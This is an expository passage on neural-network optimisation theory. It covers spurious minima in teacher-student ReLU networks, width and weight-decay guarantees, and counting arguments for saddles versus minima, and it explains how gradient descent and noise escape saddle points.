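Unlike the single unit, the two copies can move apart, with the weights of one changing by a small vector δ and those of the other by −δ. For inputs on which both copies are active, the changes cancel. The sum of their outputs changes only for inputs close to the old unit's kink, where one copy is active and the other is not, and there it can only increase. If the student's output is too low, on average, along the kink, moving the copies apart lowers the loss. The Hessian then has a negative eigenvalue, so the old minimum has become a strict saddle.

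The flipped unit in the six-unit minimum is a case of this. If it is split in half, the Hessian formula with the published weights gives negative curvature for every δ perpendicular to the unit. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect in their dynamics. When they slightly perturbed the weights at spurious minima of the equal-width problem, the network returned to the minimum, but it moved away if they had first added an inactive unit.

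Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied how extra units change the landscape of this problem. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of one result, splitting a unit at a spurious minimum of the equal-width problem always creates a direction of negative curvature, provided the student's weight vectors are not too long in total. At equal widths the loss is strongly convex around the global minima, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. With any number of extra units it is not even convex there, although most directions still lead gradient descent towards a global minimum. The easier training therefore does not come from a more regular landscape around the global minima.

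### Which minima survive

Splitting a unit into copies does not create a path to lower loss if the student's output is too high along that unit's kink, because moving the copies apart then raises the loss. One of the student's units meets this condition at the three-unit minimum from *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, described in the previous section, so that minimum remains at every larger width. The teacher in that example has two inputs and three units, with weight vectors at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°.

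How the network is widened also matters. The same paper contains a proof that, with three or more inputs, no spurious minimum of this problem can include a unit whose output weight is zero. Such a unit can turn in any direction without changing the loss. If it turns to a direction in which the student's error is not already balanced, giving it a small output weight lowers the loss. This result depends on normally distributed inputs, which cover the whole input space. With a finite dataset, all the data can end up on one side of a unit's kink.

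The minima that trapped 18-unit students in the table above need at least two flipped units, and the extra unit takes part in the compensation. They do not come from splitting a unit in a 17-unit minimum or adding a silent one, so checking whether the 17-unit minima turn into saddles would miss them.

The linear half of the ReLU also suggests a more direct remedy than width, a *linear skip connection*, which adds a trained term b·x to the student's output. This term can supply the missing linear part, so other units no longer have to lean and a flipped unit is as good as an unflipped one. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* proves that the skip removes every spurious minimum where the student's output weights are non-negative, if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors lie in one plane.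 The weight vectors of the perpendicular teachers with six or more units do not lie in a plane, so for those teachers the result remains a conjecture. The theorem also concerns only the landscape and does not guarantee that gradient descent converges.

### Harder and easier teachers

Teachers with perpendicular weight vectors and positive output weights are a special case. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, varied the teacher and trained students with biases and adjustable output weights on finite datasets. They counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

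Students did best on teachers whose units pointed in directions as different as possible, with half the output weights +1 and half −1. They did worse on teachers with random normal weights, and worst when all the units pointed into one narrow cone and had the same output sign. This ranking held for ReLU, smoothed ReLU and tanh units. Success became rarer with more teacher units and more common with more inputs. In earlier experiments cited by Sandbrink and colleagues, even students twice as wide as their teachers rarely matched some of them, so the rule that two extra units suffice does not hold for all teachers.

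In some failed students, all the kinks lay among the data but the units had settled into a wrong arrangement, such as two student units matching the same teacher unit. In others, one or more kinks had moved past the edge of the data, so those units were dead or linear on every example. This second outcome was common when the teacher's units shared an output sign. It resembles the constructed minima of the previous section, where every unit is active on all the data, but here training reached it from ordinary random weights.

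A single-unit problem shows how a kink can move outside the range of the data. With unlimited normally distributed data and output weights that are always optimal, there is no spurious minimum, but if the student starts at a large angle to the teacher, its kink first moves far out and then returns. With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, the kink of such a student moves past the last example, the gradient that would bring it back vanishes, and it stays there. Students that started with the wrong output sign never succeeded. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore made the output weights learn faster and the hidden biases more slowly, which raised the success rate substantially. Replacing gradient flow with Adam did not raise it substantially.

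### What width guarantees

For a finite dataset, theorists usually judge how wide a network is by comparing its width m with the number of examples n, which doesn't require a teacher network. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, review the guarantees for networks with one hidden ReLU layer.

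If there are more hidden units than examples, the loss has *no bad valleys*, meaning that from any weights, a continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss rising. This rules out strict spurious minima, where the loss is lower than at all nearby points, but not flat ones, such as the non-attracting regions in the previous section.

A smaller width is enough if only most of the landscape has to be free of spurious critical points. As in the work on starting regions in the previous section, a region is a set of weights for which the same units are active on the same examples. Once the width m is somewhat larger than n/d, where d is the number of inputs, only a small fraction of the regions contain spurious critical points at which the loss is differentiable. For CIFAR-10, n/d is about 16. This result counts regions and ignores their volume, so the regions with spurious critical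 points could still contain many of the starting points if they are large.

Other theorems show that gradient descent fits the data when the network is very wide and its initial weights are large. The hidden weights then hardly move while the output weights change, and the squared loss is convex in the output weights alone. Separate results show that gradient flow can reach a global minimum in infinitely wide networks with smooth units while the hidden weights do move. Huang and colleagues point out that such limits do not specify how wide a finite network has to be.

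Small initial weights can undo the benefit of width. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to a spurious minimum if their initial weights are small enough. When the weights start this small, the units first rotate towards a few shared directions while they are still tiny, and a network with many units then behaves like one with few.

### Weight decay asks for far more

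Most of these guarantees leave out *weight decay*, a standard technique that adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, where w contains all the weights. Boursier and colleagues proved that with weight decay, the required width grows from about n/d to about the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ.

Their argument resembles the coupon collector's problem, with activation patterns as the coupons. A hidden unit's activation pattern is the list of examples on which it is active, and there are at most about min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) possible patterns. Some globally optimal network uses only n + 1 units, each with a different pattern. If a region of weight space contains units with all those patterns, it contains a global minimum and no spurious local minimum. A random region is likely to contain them all only if the network has at least roughly as many units as there are possible patterns.

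For mutually perpendicular inputs, the requirement cannot be much weaker. Let n* be the number of positive targets or the number of negative targets, whichever is larger. If λ is not too large and the hidden weights start in random directions, gradient flow fails to reach the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m/2^(n*). With 100 perpendicular inputs, half of them with positive targets, a network of a million units has less than one chance in a billion of reaching it.

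Missing the global minimum is less serious here than in the teacher-student problem, because a run that misses it can still have a tiny error on the training examples. With a small weight-decay penalty, many settings of the weights fit the data almost perfectly, and the global minimum is the one with the smallest weights. Without weight decay, a width of order log n is enough for gradient flow to fit every example when the data are perpendicular.

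With small initial weights, even unlimited width does not guarantee that training reaches the global minimum. Boursier and colleagues constructed a family of datasets, with as many examples as input dimensions, on which a network of any width from two units up learns a function that a single ReLU unit could compute. The squared error is tiny, but two units with different directions would achieve the same error with smaller weights. Training usually ends at a saddle, because it has shrunk some units to zero, and these could form the better network. The result that gradient descent avoids strict saddles does not apply here, because it assumes a smooth loss, and a ReLU network's loss is not smooth where all the weights of a unit are zero.

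### A map of nine weights

Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, studied a network with two logistic hidden units and nine weights. It learns exclusive-or, which means the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. For one solution, they plotted the loss as each of the 36 pairs of weights varied and the other seven weights stayed fixed at their values in that solution.

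The planes look like terraces, with steep slopes between levels at about 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The levels are a quarter apart because there are four cases, and each one the network gets completely wrong adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. On one plane, a run of gradient descent ended in a trench at about 0.25, separated from the solution by a ridge. On another, two runs started close together at a loss near 0.5. One soon reached zero, while the other was still just below 0.5 after millions of steps.

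These runs trained only the two weights of their plane. Changing the other seven might have let them get around the ridge, so the stuck runs do not show that the full nine-weight loss has spurious minima. When all nine weights were trained from small random values, the loss stayed near 0.25 for about 70,000 steps and then fell towards zero. During those steps the two hidden units had almost the same output. This is an example of a plateau near duplicated units, which a later section covers.

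Yang and colleagues also estimated how much of the weight space lies at each loss level, for networks with up to 18 hidden units. With one hidden unit, no weights give zero loss. With a few, most of the space lies on the terraces and very little in between, with small additional peaks at intermediate loss levels. These peaks fade as units are added, which they interpret as barriers disappearing. The evidence that training gets easier is weaker than the evidence that the landscape changes. At the same step size, the 18-unit network did not leave its first plateau noticeably sooner than the two-unit network, and was faster only in the final approach to zero loss.

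## Whether large networks have mostly saddles instead of bad minima

Small networks often get trapped at points where the loss curves upward in every direction. The first premise of the escape argument is that this should hardly ever happen in a large network, because a critical point with millions of directions almost always has one that leads down. This reasoning holds for random functions but is weaker for neural networks, because their known bad minima come from the network's structure, not from chance.

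### The counting argument

Suppose the Hessian at a critical point has n eigenvalues, and each is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. The point is a minimum only if all n are positive, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. About a quarter of such points would be minima in a network with two weights, compared with about one in 10³⁰ in a network with a hundred.

The eigenvalues of a real Hessian depend on each other, and positive ones become more common as the loss falls. The physicists Alan Bray and David Dean took account of both facts in 2007, for random functions of many variables whose values follow a normal distribution. Dauphin and colleagues applied their result to neural networks. It builds on Wigner's semicircle law. If the entries of a large symmetric matrix are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, the histogram of its eigenvalues is a semicircle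 centred on zero, so half of them are negative. At a critical point of a random function the histogram is still a semicircle, but its centre c moves to the right as the loss falls. If the semicircle has radius R, the share of negative eigenvalues is

½ − (1/π)·[(c/R)·√(1 − c²/R²) + arcsin(c/R)].

The share of directions that curve downward is 50% for c = 0, about 20% for c = R/2 and about 2% for c = 0.9R. It reaches zero at c = R, which happens only when the loss is close to its global minimum. Critical points that deviate noticeably from this relation between loss and curvature become exponentially rare as n grows, so a critical point with a high loss is almost certainly a saddle with many downward directions.

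This result assumes that the loss is a typical random function, with no structure linking its curvatures in different directions. It also concerns only the proportion of critical points that are bad minima. The number of critical points grows exponentially with n, so bad minima can be a tiny share of them and still be numerous.

### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive such a random function from a neural network. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it if every unit on the path is active, and nothing otherwise. They then made several simplifying assumptions:

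- Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network many paths start at the same input.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
- Many weights are redundant, and the paths share the remaining distinct weights evenly.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Up to constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i₁, …, i_H)·w(i₁)⋯w(i_H),

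where H is the number of layers of weights, Λ measures the size of the network, the X are independent normal random numbers, and the sum runs over all ways of choosing H weights. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet. Mathematicians had already counted its critical points.

When Λ is large, almost every critical point with a loss above −ΛE∞ is a saddle whose number of negative Hessian eigenvalues grows with Λ, where E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H). The minima, and the saddles with only a few negative eigenvalues, lie in a band between that level and the lowest loss. For H = 3, the formulas give −1.633Λ for the top of the band and −1.657Λ for the bottom, while random weights have a loss near zero. Training that reaches the top of the band has therefore achieved more than 98% of the possible reduction in loss.

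In this model, minima become a vanishing share of critical points as the size Λ grows, but their number still grows exponentially. For H = 3, the expected number of critical points grows like e^(0.35Λ) and the number of minima like e^(0.013Λ). Inside the band, minima far outnumber saddles, so training should end in a minimum that is almost as good as the best one. Reaching the best one would take exponentially long.

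Choromanska and colleagues described their assumptions as possibly unrealistic. Kawaguchi pointed out that the simplified loss doesn't depend on the targets, so it is the same whatever the network has to learn. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, called the assumptions very strong and extended the analysis to units other than ReLUs.

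The assumption about active paths most weakens the model's conclusions about bad minima. In a real ReLU network, whether a unit is active depends on its weights and its input, and the bad minima built from linear fits rely on this dependence. The model instead treats paths as active at random, regardless of weights and input, so it cannot contain these minima.

Choromanska and colleagues also trained real networks. They shrank the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10×10 pixels, and trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths from 25 to 500 units. After rescaling, the test losses of the 1,000 runs varied less at larger widths. They concluded that poor local minima are a major problem for small networks and become gradually less important as networks grow. For networks with 10 to 100 hidden units, they also computed the Hessian where SGD stopped and found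 that at most about 1% of the curvatures were negative. These measurements do not test whether critical points at high loss are saddles, because they cover only the points where training stopped, none of which had high loss.

### Searching small networks for critical points

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction about high-loss points by using Newton's method to find critical points of every kind. Near a critical point, let v be the displacement from it along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The gradient in that direction is λv. Gradient descent moves by −ηλv, which leads away from the point if λ is negative. Newton's method divides the gradient by λ and moves by −v, which leads straight to the point whether λ is positive or negative. Newton's method is therefore well suited to finding saddles, which also makes it a poor way to train a network.

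The networks were small, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images again had 10×10 pixels. On MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches, half starting from weights saved during training, with some noise added, and half from random weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data and searched from the weights each had reached.

In both cases, the points they found with higher loss had a larger share of negative curvatures, as the theory of random functions predicts. The histograms of the eigenvalues also shifted to the left as the loss rose, as predicted, but they were not semicircles and had a large peak at zero.

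Dauphin and colleagues also tested their *saddle-free Newton method* on training that had stalled. The method divides the gradient in each direction by |λ| instead of λ, so it keeps the speed of Newton's method but moves away from saddles. They used SGD to train a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce MNIST images, and its mean squared error stalled at 1.0. When they switched to the new method, the error fell to 0.57. SGD had evidently not been stuck at a minimum, but it may not have been near a saddle either. SGD is also slow along a valley floor with slightly positive curvature, and rescaling by curvature speeds up training there too.

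### Linear networks have no bad minima

For networks without nonlinear units, mathematicians have proved stronger results than the counting argument gives. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that in a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

An *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input, shows why. In one example, a linear network with four hidden units receives 16 inputs that vary independently, with variances 1, 2, …, 16. At a critical point, the network reproduces some set of at most four inputs perfectly and drops the rest, and its loss is the sum of the dropped inputs' variances. There are 2,517 such sets. The best set contains the inputs with variances 13 to 16 and gives a loss of 78.

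Suppose the network keeps an input with variance 5 and drops one with variance 9. If it turns by a small angle φ from the first towards the second, it captures a variance of 5cos²φ + 9sin²φ, so the loss changes by −4sin²φ. The second derivative of this change is negative at φ = 0, so the point is a strict saddle. A similar improvement is available at each of the 2,516 sets other than the best.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem in 2016 to any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. With two or more hidden layers, however, some saddles are degenerate, which does not happen with one. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that every local minimum is still global for any convex differentiable loss, if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. If the convex loss is not differentiable, even linear networks can have bad minima.

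Sun and colleagues describe a short proof for squared error. A linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L multiplies its input by the single matrix R = W_L⋯W₁, and R can be any matrix whose rank does not exceed the narrowest layer's width. The proof has two steps:

1. Every local minimum of the loss as a function of the weights has the same value as some local minimum of the loss as a function of R.
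2. The loss as a function of R has no spurious local minima.

### Why the theorem does not carry over

Step 1 fails for ReLU networks. At the bad minimum in the three-point example, a slightly different function has a lower loss, but the network needs quite different weights to compute it.

Kawaguchi stated a version of the theorem for ReLU networks. It assumes that paths are active at random, independently of the inputs and the weights, and its loss compares the targets with the output averaged over this randomness. The averaging reduces the network to a linear one.

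Even with one unit and one training example, the activation function can determine whether spurious minima exist. Let the loss be (1 − vφ(w))², where φ is the activation function. Sun and colleagues report that this loss has spurious minima if and only if φ has a local minimum or maximum at which its value is zero. For example, φ(t) = t² gives a spurious minimum at w = 0, v = −1. The output there is 0 and the target is 1, but no small changes to w and v can make the output positive. The function t² + 1 has a minimum value of 1, and a strictly increasing φ has no local minimum or maximum, so neither gives the loss spurious minima.

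The three-point example also shows where the counting argument goes wrong. A network with a thousand hidden units has 3,001 weights, so by the counting argument a minimum would require all 3,001 eigenvalues of the Hessian to be positive. But near the bad minimum the loss depends on the weights only through the slope and intercept of a straight line, so the Hessian there has two positive eigenvalues and 2,999 that are zero. Adding units adds only zero eigenvalues, so the bad minimum persists at any width.

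The spurious minima of teacher-student networks curve upward in every direction. They have a low loss, as the argument would predict, but training often ends in one, about 94% of the time for networks with 20 units and 400 weights.

### Searches that stop in the wrong place

A separate problem with the measurements by Dauphin and colleagues is that searches like theirs often stop at points that are not critical, as Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) found in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*.

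One way to look for critical points is to minimise the squared length of the gradient, G(w) = ½‖∇L(w)‖². By the chain rule,

∇G = H∇L.

The product H∇L of the Hessian and the gradient is zero at a critical point of L. It is also zero wherever the gradient is nonzero but lies in the *null space* of the Hessian, the set of directions that H maps to zero. A small move from such a point does not change the gradient's length to first order, so a search that follows the slope of that length stalls there. Newton's method stalls at the same points, because its step ignores the part of the gradient in the null space. Frye and colleagues call these points *gradient-flat*.

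A one-variable version of their example is f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 the second derivative is zero and the slope has a local minimum of about 3.3. A search that reduces the squared slope in small steps ends at √2 if it starts to the right of −√2. Gradient descent on f does not stop there, because f still decreases towards x = −3.

In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) tested whether the search methods work by running them on the linear network with 16 inputs and four hidden units, whose critical points are all known. The methods found critical points but did not sample them evenly. The results were reliable only with a strict test, which accepted a point if the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. When Frye and colleagues stopped searches on such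 a network at 10⁻² in the 2020 paper, the measured relation between loss and negative curvature was far from the true one.

They then turned to a nonlinear autoencoder with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4×4 pixels, and ran 100 searches of 500 iterations each:

| Where the search ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Likely critical point (squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
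| Gradient-flat region | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

In 89 of the 100 runs, the search passed through at least one gradient-flat point, where the gradient lies almost entirely in the null space of the Hessian. When Frye and colleagues plotted the loss of the points that were most gradient-flat against their share of negative curvatures, they got the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues reported. The few likely critical points did not follow this curve. They had the same loss as a network with all weights at zero, and only a small share of their curvatures were negative. In another experiment, a search found a bad local minimum for a network with more capacity than it needed to fit 50 randomly labelled images.

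Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient was at the points they counted, so nobody can check how many were critical points. Frye and colleagues suspect that most were not, though their own networks were tiny. This removes much of the direct evidence that large networks have mostly saddles instead of bad minima, but it does not refute the claim.

The null space is also large in the networks that people use. If a network with one output and squared error fits all n examples exactly, its Hessian is a sum of n rank-one matrices, so it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the network has. With ten outputs per example, the limit is 10n. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at least 95% of the eigenvalues would be zero at an exact fit.

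A semicircular spectrum is very different from this, since at most 1.3% of its eigenvalues can lie within a hundredth of its radius of zero. If most curvatures are close to zero, the coin toss in the counting argument has a third outcome besides positive and negative. A critical point without negative eigenvalues may then be a minimum, part of a flat region of minima, or a degenerate saddle, and the second derivatives alone cannot distinguish them.

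### Exact counts in simpler models

Newer work still counts minima, but it treats only the data as random instead of assuming that the loss itself is a random Gaussian function. The loss is a sum over examples, as in real training. The main tool is the *Kac–Rice formula*, which gives the expected number of minima as an integral over all weights. The integrand is the probability density of a zero gradient at those weights, multiplied by the average absolute value of the Hessian's determinant given a zero gradient, where Hessians with negative eigenvalues contribute zero to the average.

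Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, applied it to phase retrieval. The task is to recover an unknown vector of d numbers from n measurements, each the square of the unknown vector's inner product with a known random vector. This amounts to training a single unit that squares its input. The landscape depends on the ratio n/d, the number of examples per weight. The most important region is where the weights have no resemblance to the true vector, because training from a random start begins there.

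In that region, local minima disappear once there are about 7.5 examples per weight. Below this ratio, their expected number can be exponentially large, and they all lie in a band of loss values that narrows as data are added. Saddles with few negative eigenvalues remain however large the ratio is. So in this model, once there are enough data, the remaining bad critical points are saddles, as the first premise of the escape argument requires. The derivation is not a full proof, because it relies partly on non-rigorous methods from theoretical physics.

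Many of the counted minima turn out to be saddles with even fewer examples. At 6.5 examples per weight, the formula still allows exponentially many minima, but a finer analysis of the Hessian finds one negative eigenvalue, separate from the rest, whose eigenvector is partly aligned with the true vector. The basic formula misses it because a single eigenvalue does not affect the overall histogram of eigenvalues.

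Maillard and colleagues compared this with gradient descent on problems with 512 weights. To limit distortions from the problem's small size, they held the weights' resemblance to the true vector fixed for a while, then let training run freely. Where gradient descent got trapped, the loss and the eigenvalue histogram closely matched the predictions. It began to succeed at about the ratio where typical minima acquire the negative eigenvalue, before the count of minima reaches zero.

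Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, proved a related result for a broader class of models, whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. Under suitable conditions, once the number of examples per weight exceeds a constant, all local minima in a large region have the same training loss and the same distance from the true weights, up to differences that vanish as the problem grows. Earlier general results needed the number of examples per weight to grow with the logarithm of the number of weights.

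Their test case is linear regression with the Tukey loss, which levels off for large errors so that outliers have little influence. At one noise level, calculations and simulations suggest a threshold of about five examples per weight. Above the threshold, gradient descent runs from 30 random starts on the same data reached the same solution, and below it they reached very different ones. Other minima with a much higher loss may still exist far from the true weights, where the Tukey loss is flat.

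In both studies, the landscape becomes simple because there are several examples per weight. ResNet-18 has more than 200 weights per CIFAR-10 training image, so neither threshold applies to it.

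## Escaping saddles by gradient descent and by noise

Even if every bad critical point of a network is a saddle, training still has to escape it in a practical number of steps. The third premise of the escape argument is that noise and momentum make escape from strict saddles quick. Plain gradient descent also escapes strict saddles, and a short calculation shows how long it takes.

### How long an escape takes

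Let the Hessian at a strict saddle have a negative eigenvalue −γ, and let s be the distance of the weights from the saddle along the matching eigenvector. The slope of the loss in that direction is −γs, so a gradient step of size η changes s to s + ηγs. Every step multiplies the distance by the same number, and after t steps

sₜ = (1 + ηγ)ᵗ·s₀.

The time to reach a distance r is therefore

t = ln(r/s₀)/ln(1 + ηγ) ≈ ln(r/s₀)/(ηγ).

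With ηγ = 0.001 and a start one millionth away from the saddle, the distance reaches 1 after about 13,800 steps. Starting a thousand times closer adds only about 6,900 steps, because the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the starting distance. Curvature matters much more, since a saddle that curves down ten times less takes ten times as long to leave. If the starting distance s₀ is exactly zero, gradient descent never leaves the saddle.

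The loss barely changes during most of this time. It falls by ½γs², and halfway through the 13,800 steps s is only 0.001, so the loss has fallen by a millionth of its total drop at s = 1.

### Random starts almost never end at a strict saddle

As with the first toy network, gradient descent on an exactly quadratic loss converges to a strict saddle only if the starting point has no displacement from the saddle in any downhill direction. A random start has zero probability of meeting this condition.

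A real loss is only approximately quadratic near the saddle, and training may start far from it. Lee and colleagues extended the argument to this case in four steps.

1. Near the saddle, the points from which gradient descent never leaves the neighbourhood lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. This follows from the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about repeated maps. The surface has zero volume.
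2. A run that converges to the saddle must at some step enter the neighbourhood and stay there, so from then on it lies on this surface.
3. If the step size is below 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change, each gradient step has a smooth inverse. Undoing a step therefore turns a set of zero volume into another set of zero volume.
4. The starting points that lead to the saddle are those that reach the surface after one step, two steps, three steps and so on. A countable collection of sets with zero volume still has zero volume.

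The theorem assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives and that L is finite everywhere. Even the toy loss ½(ab − 1)² violates the second assumption, because its curvature increases without limit as the weights grow. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removes the need for a global L and also covers saddles that form continuous sets. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raises the step-size limit from 1/L to 2/L under an extra condition. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proves that several related methods, such as updating one block of weights at a time, also almost always avoid saddles. Like the original theorem, these extensions don't bound the escape time.

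### A chain of saddles

A single strict saddle delays gradient descent only briefly unless the starting point is extremely close to it, and a random starting point rarely is. But while leaving one saddle, gradient descent can move extremely close to a later one. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a loss on which this happens repeatedly.

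Two saddles are enough to show the mechanism. Around the first, the loss is −γx₁² + Lx₂² with L larger than γ, so x₁ grows and x₂ shrinks. Once x₁ is large enough, the weights reach the region of the second saddle, where the loss curves upward in x₁ and falls only along x₂. But x₂ has been shrinking throughout the first escape, so it is now very close to zero and the second escape is slow. Escaping both saddles takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as long as escaping the first.

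In a milder case, each step multiplies the growing coordinate by 1.1 and all the others by 0.9. Every coordinate starts at 0.01, and an escape ends when the growing one reaches 1. The first escape takes 49 steps, the next four take 103, 217, 457 and 962, and the twentieth would take nearly 70 million.

Du and colleagues joined d such regions with smooth polynomial pieces and mirrored the result in every coordinate. The resulting function has d saddles on the way to any of its 2ᵈ local minima. They proved that gradient descent from a uniformly random point of the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ stays well away from every minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. With the constants in their proof, that number is at least 3.72ᵈ⁻¹, or about 136,000 steps for d = 10 and 69 billion for d = 20. The same holds for normally distributed starts. In their simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, the flat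 stretches in the loss curve of plain gradient descent grew longer by a fixed factor from one saddle to the next.

The function is well behaved in that its size and the bounds on its derivatives grow only polynomially with d. But Du and colleagues designed it to be slow for gradient descent, and they point out that gradient descent may do well on problems with special structure. The slowdown does not require a long chain of saddles. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of two variables on which gradient descent can need exponentially many steps, because it starts in, or moves into, an extremely thin band around the line that leads to the saddle.

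### Adding random kicks

Random noise counters the slowdown along the chain of saddles by restoring the shrunken coordinate, which has to grow for the next escape. If a random kick brought that coordinate back to about 0.01 at every saddle in the example above, each escape would take about 49 steps, and all twenty would take about 1,000.

Ge and colleagues add a random vector of length 1 to every stochastic gradient. Their theorem assumes that every point has a large gradient, a clearly negative Hessian eigenvalue, or a nearby local minimum around which the loss curves upward in all directions. With step size η, the method needs on the order of 1/η² steps to get within about √η of a local minimum. These estimates leave out factors that grow polynomially with the number of weights d. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) puts the growth at d⁴ or worse, which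 is too fast to be practical for a network with millions of weights.

Jin and colleagues improved this with *perturbed gradient descent*. It runs ordinary full-batch gradient descent, and when the gradient becomes small it moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position. It then runs for a set number of steps before it may do so again, and stops if the loss has not fallen enough. Up to a constant factor, the number of steps is

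(ℓΔ/ε²)·log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ)),

where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest loss, ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes, ε is the accuracy and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Plain gradient descent needs ℓΔ/ε² steps just to find a point with a gradient below ε, so protection against strict saddles costs only the logarithmic factor. Going from a thousand weights to a million multiplies d⁴ by 10¹² but the fourth power of the logarithm by at most 16.

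The logarithm arises because a random kick, drawn from a ball of radius r in d dimensions, has a component of only about r/√d along any one direction, including the downhill one. By the escape formula, starting at a downhill distance of r/√d instead of r adds ln(√d)/(ηγ) steps. With ηγ = 0.001, that is about 6,900 extra steps for a million weights and 13,800 for a trillion.

This estimate treats the loss as quadratic. In general, the kicks that fail to escape form a bent, pancake-like region, and the main step in the proof is to bound its volume. Jin and colleagues showed that two points in the ball cannot both be stuck if they differ by more than a small fraction of r/√d along the downhill direction. The gap between runs started from two such points grows at each step, so at least one run has to leave. The region is therefore thin everywhere, and a random kick is very unlikely to land in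 it.

The method is guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes. If all saddles are strict and ε is small enough, such a point is close to a local minimum. A degenerate saddle also meets these conditions, so the guarantee does not protect training from the saddles that the second premise of the escape argument assumes do not exist.

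*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to stochastic gradients with added noise. If the gradient on each example changes smoothly with the weights, the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁴, with only logarithmic factors in d. Without that condition, the bound gains a factor of d. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so the better bound does not cover it. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025) proves that added noise also works when many machines each hold part of the data and average their weights with their neighbours, provided the loss is smooth and all its saddles are strict.

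### Whether SGD's own noise is enough

Most people who train networks rely on the noise from random minibatches instead of adding their own, and this noise may not point in every direction. Lee and colleagues noted that minibatch noise often fails to meet Ge and colleagues' requirement. Du and colleagues expected that SGD would still need exponential time in the worst case unless its noise had some variance in every direction.

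*Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2018) replaced this requirement with a weaker one. It assumes only that the average squared component of the stochastic gradient along the eigenvector of the most negative Hessian eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number for all weights. Under this condition, perturbed gradient descent can use a single SGD step as its perturbation, and the number of steps no longer depends on d.

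They also proved a bound on the number of steps for plain SGD. It is again independent of d, but it grows like 1/ε¹⁰. Even a modest accuracy of ε = 0.1 gives ten billion steps before counting constants, so the theorem shows that SGD escapes saddles in polynomial time but doesn't explain why real training is fast.

Their measurements on neural networks are more informative. The share of uniformly random noise that falls along the direction of most negative curvature shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. The stochastic gradient's component along that direction did not shrink with width or depth, and it was larger for eigenvalues of larger magnitude. Minibatch noise therefore seems to be stronger in the directions that lead out of a saddle. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that this component may still be too small in some cases. It proposes that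 sharpness-aware minimisation, which measures the gradient after a small step uphill, can escape the saddle in those cases. Its evidence is better accuracy on rare classes, which could have other causes.

How much noise a strict saddle requires follows from the escape calculation. Suppose the noise in the gradient has standard deviation σ along the downhill direction. Each step then multiplies the average of s² by (1 + ηγ)² and adds η²σ². The early additions grow along with everything else, and together they have the same effect as a starting distance of

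σ·√(η/(2γ)).

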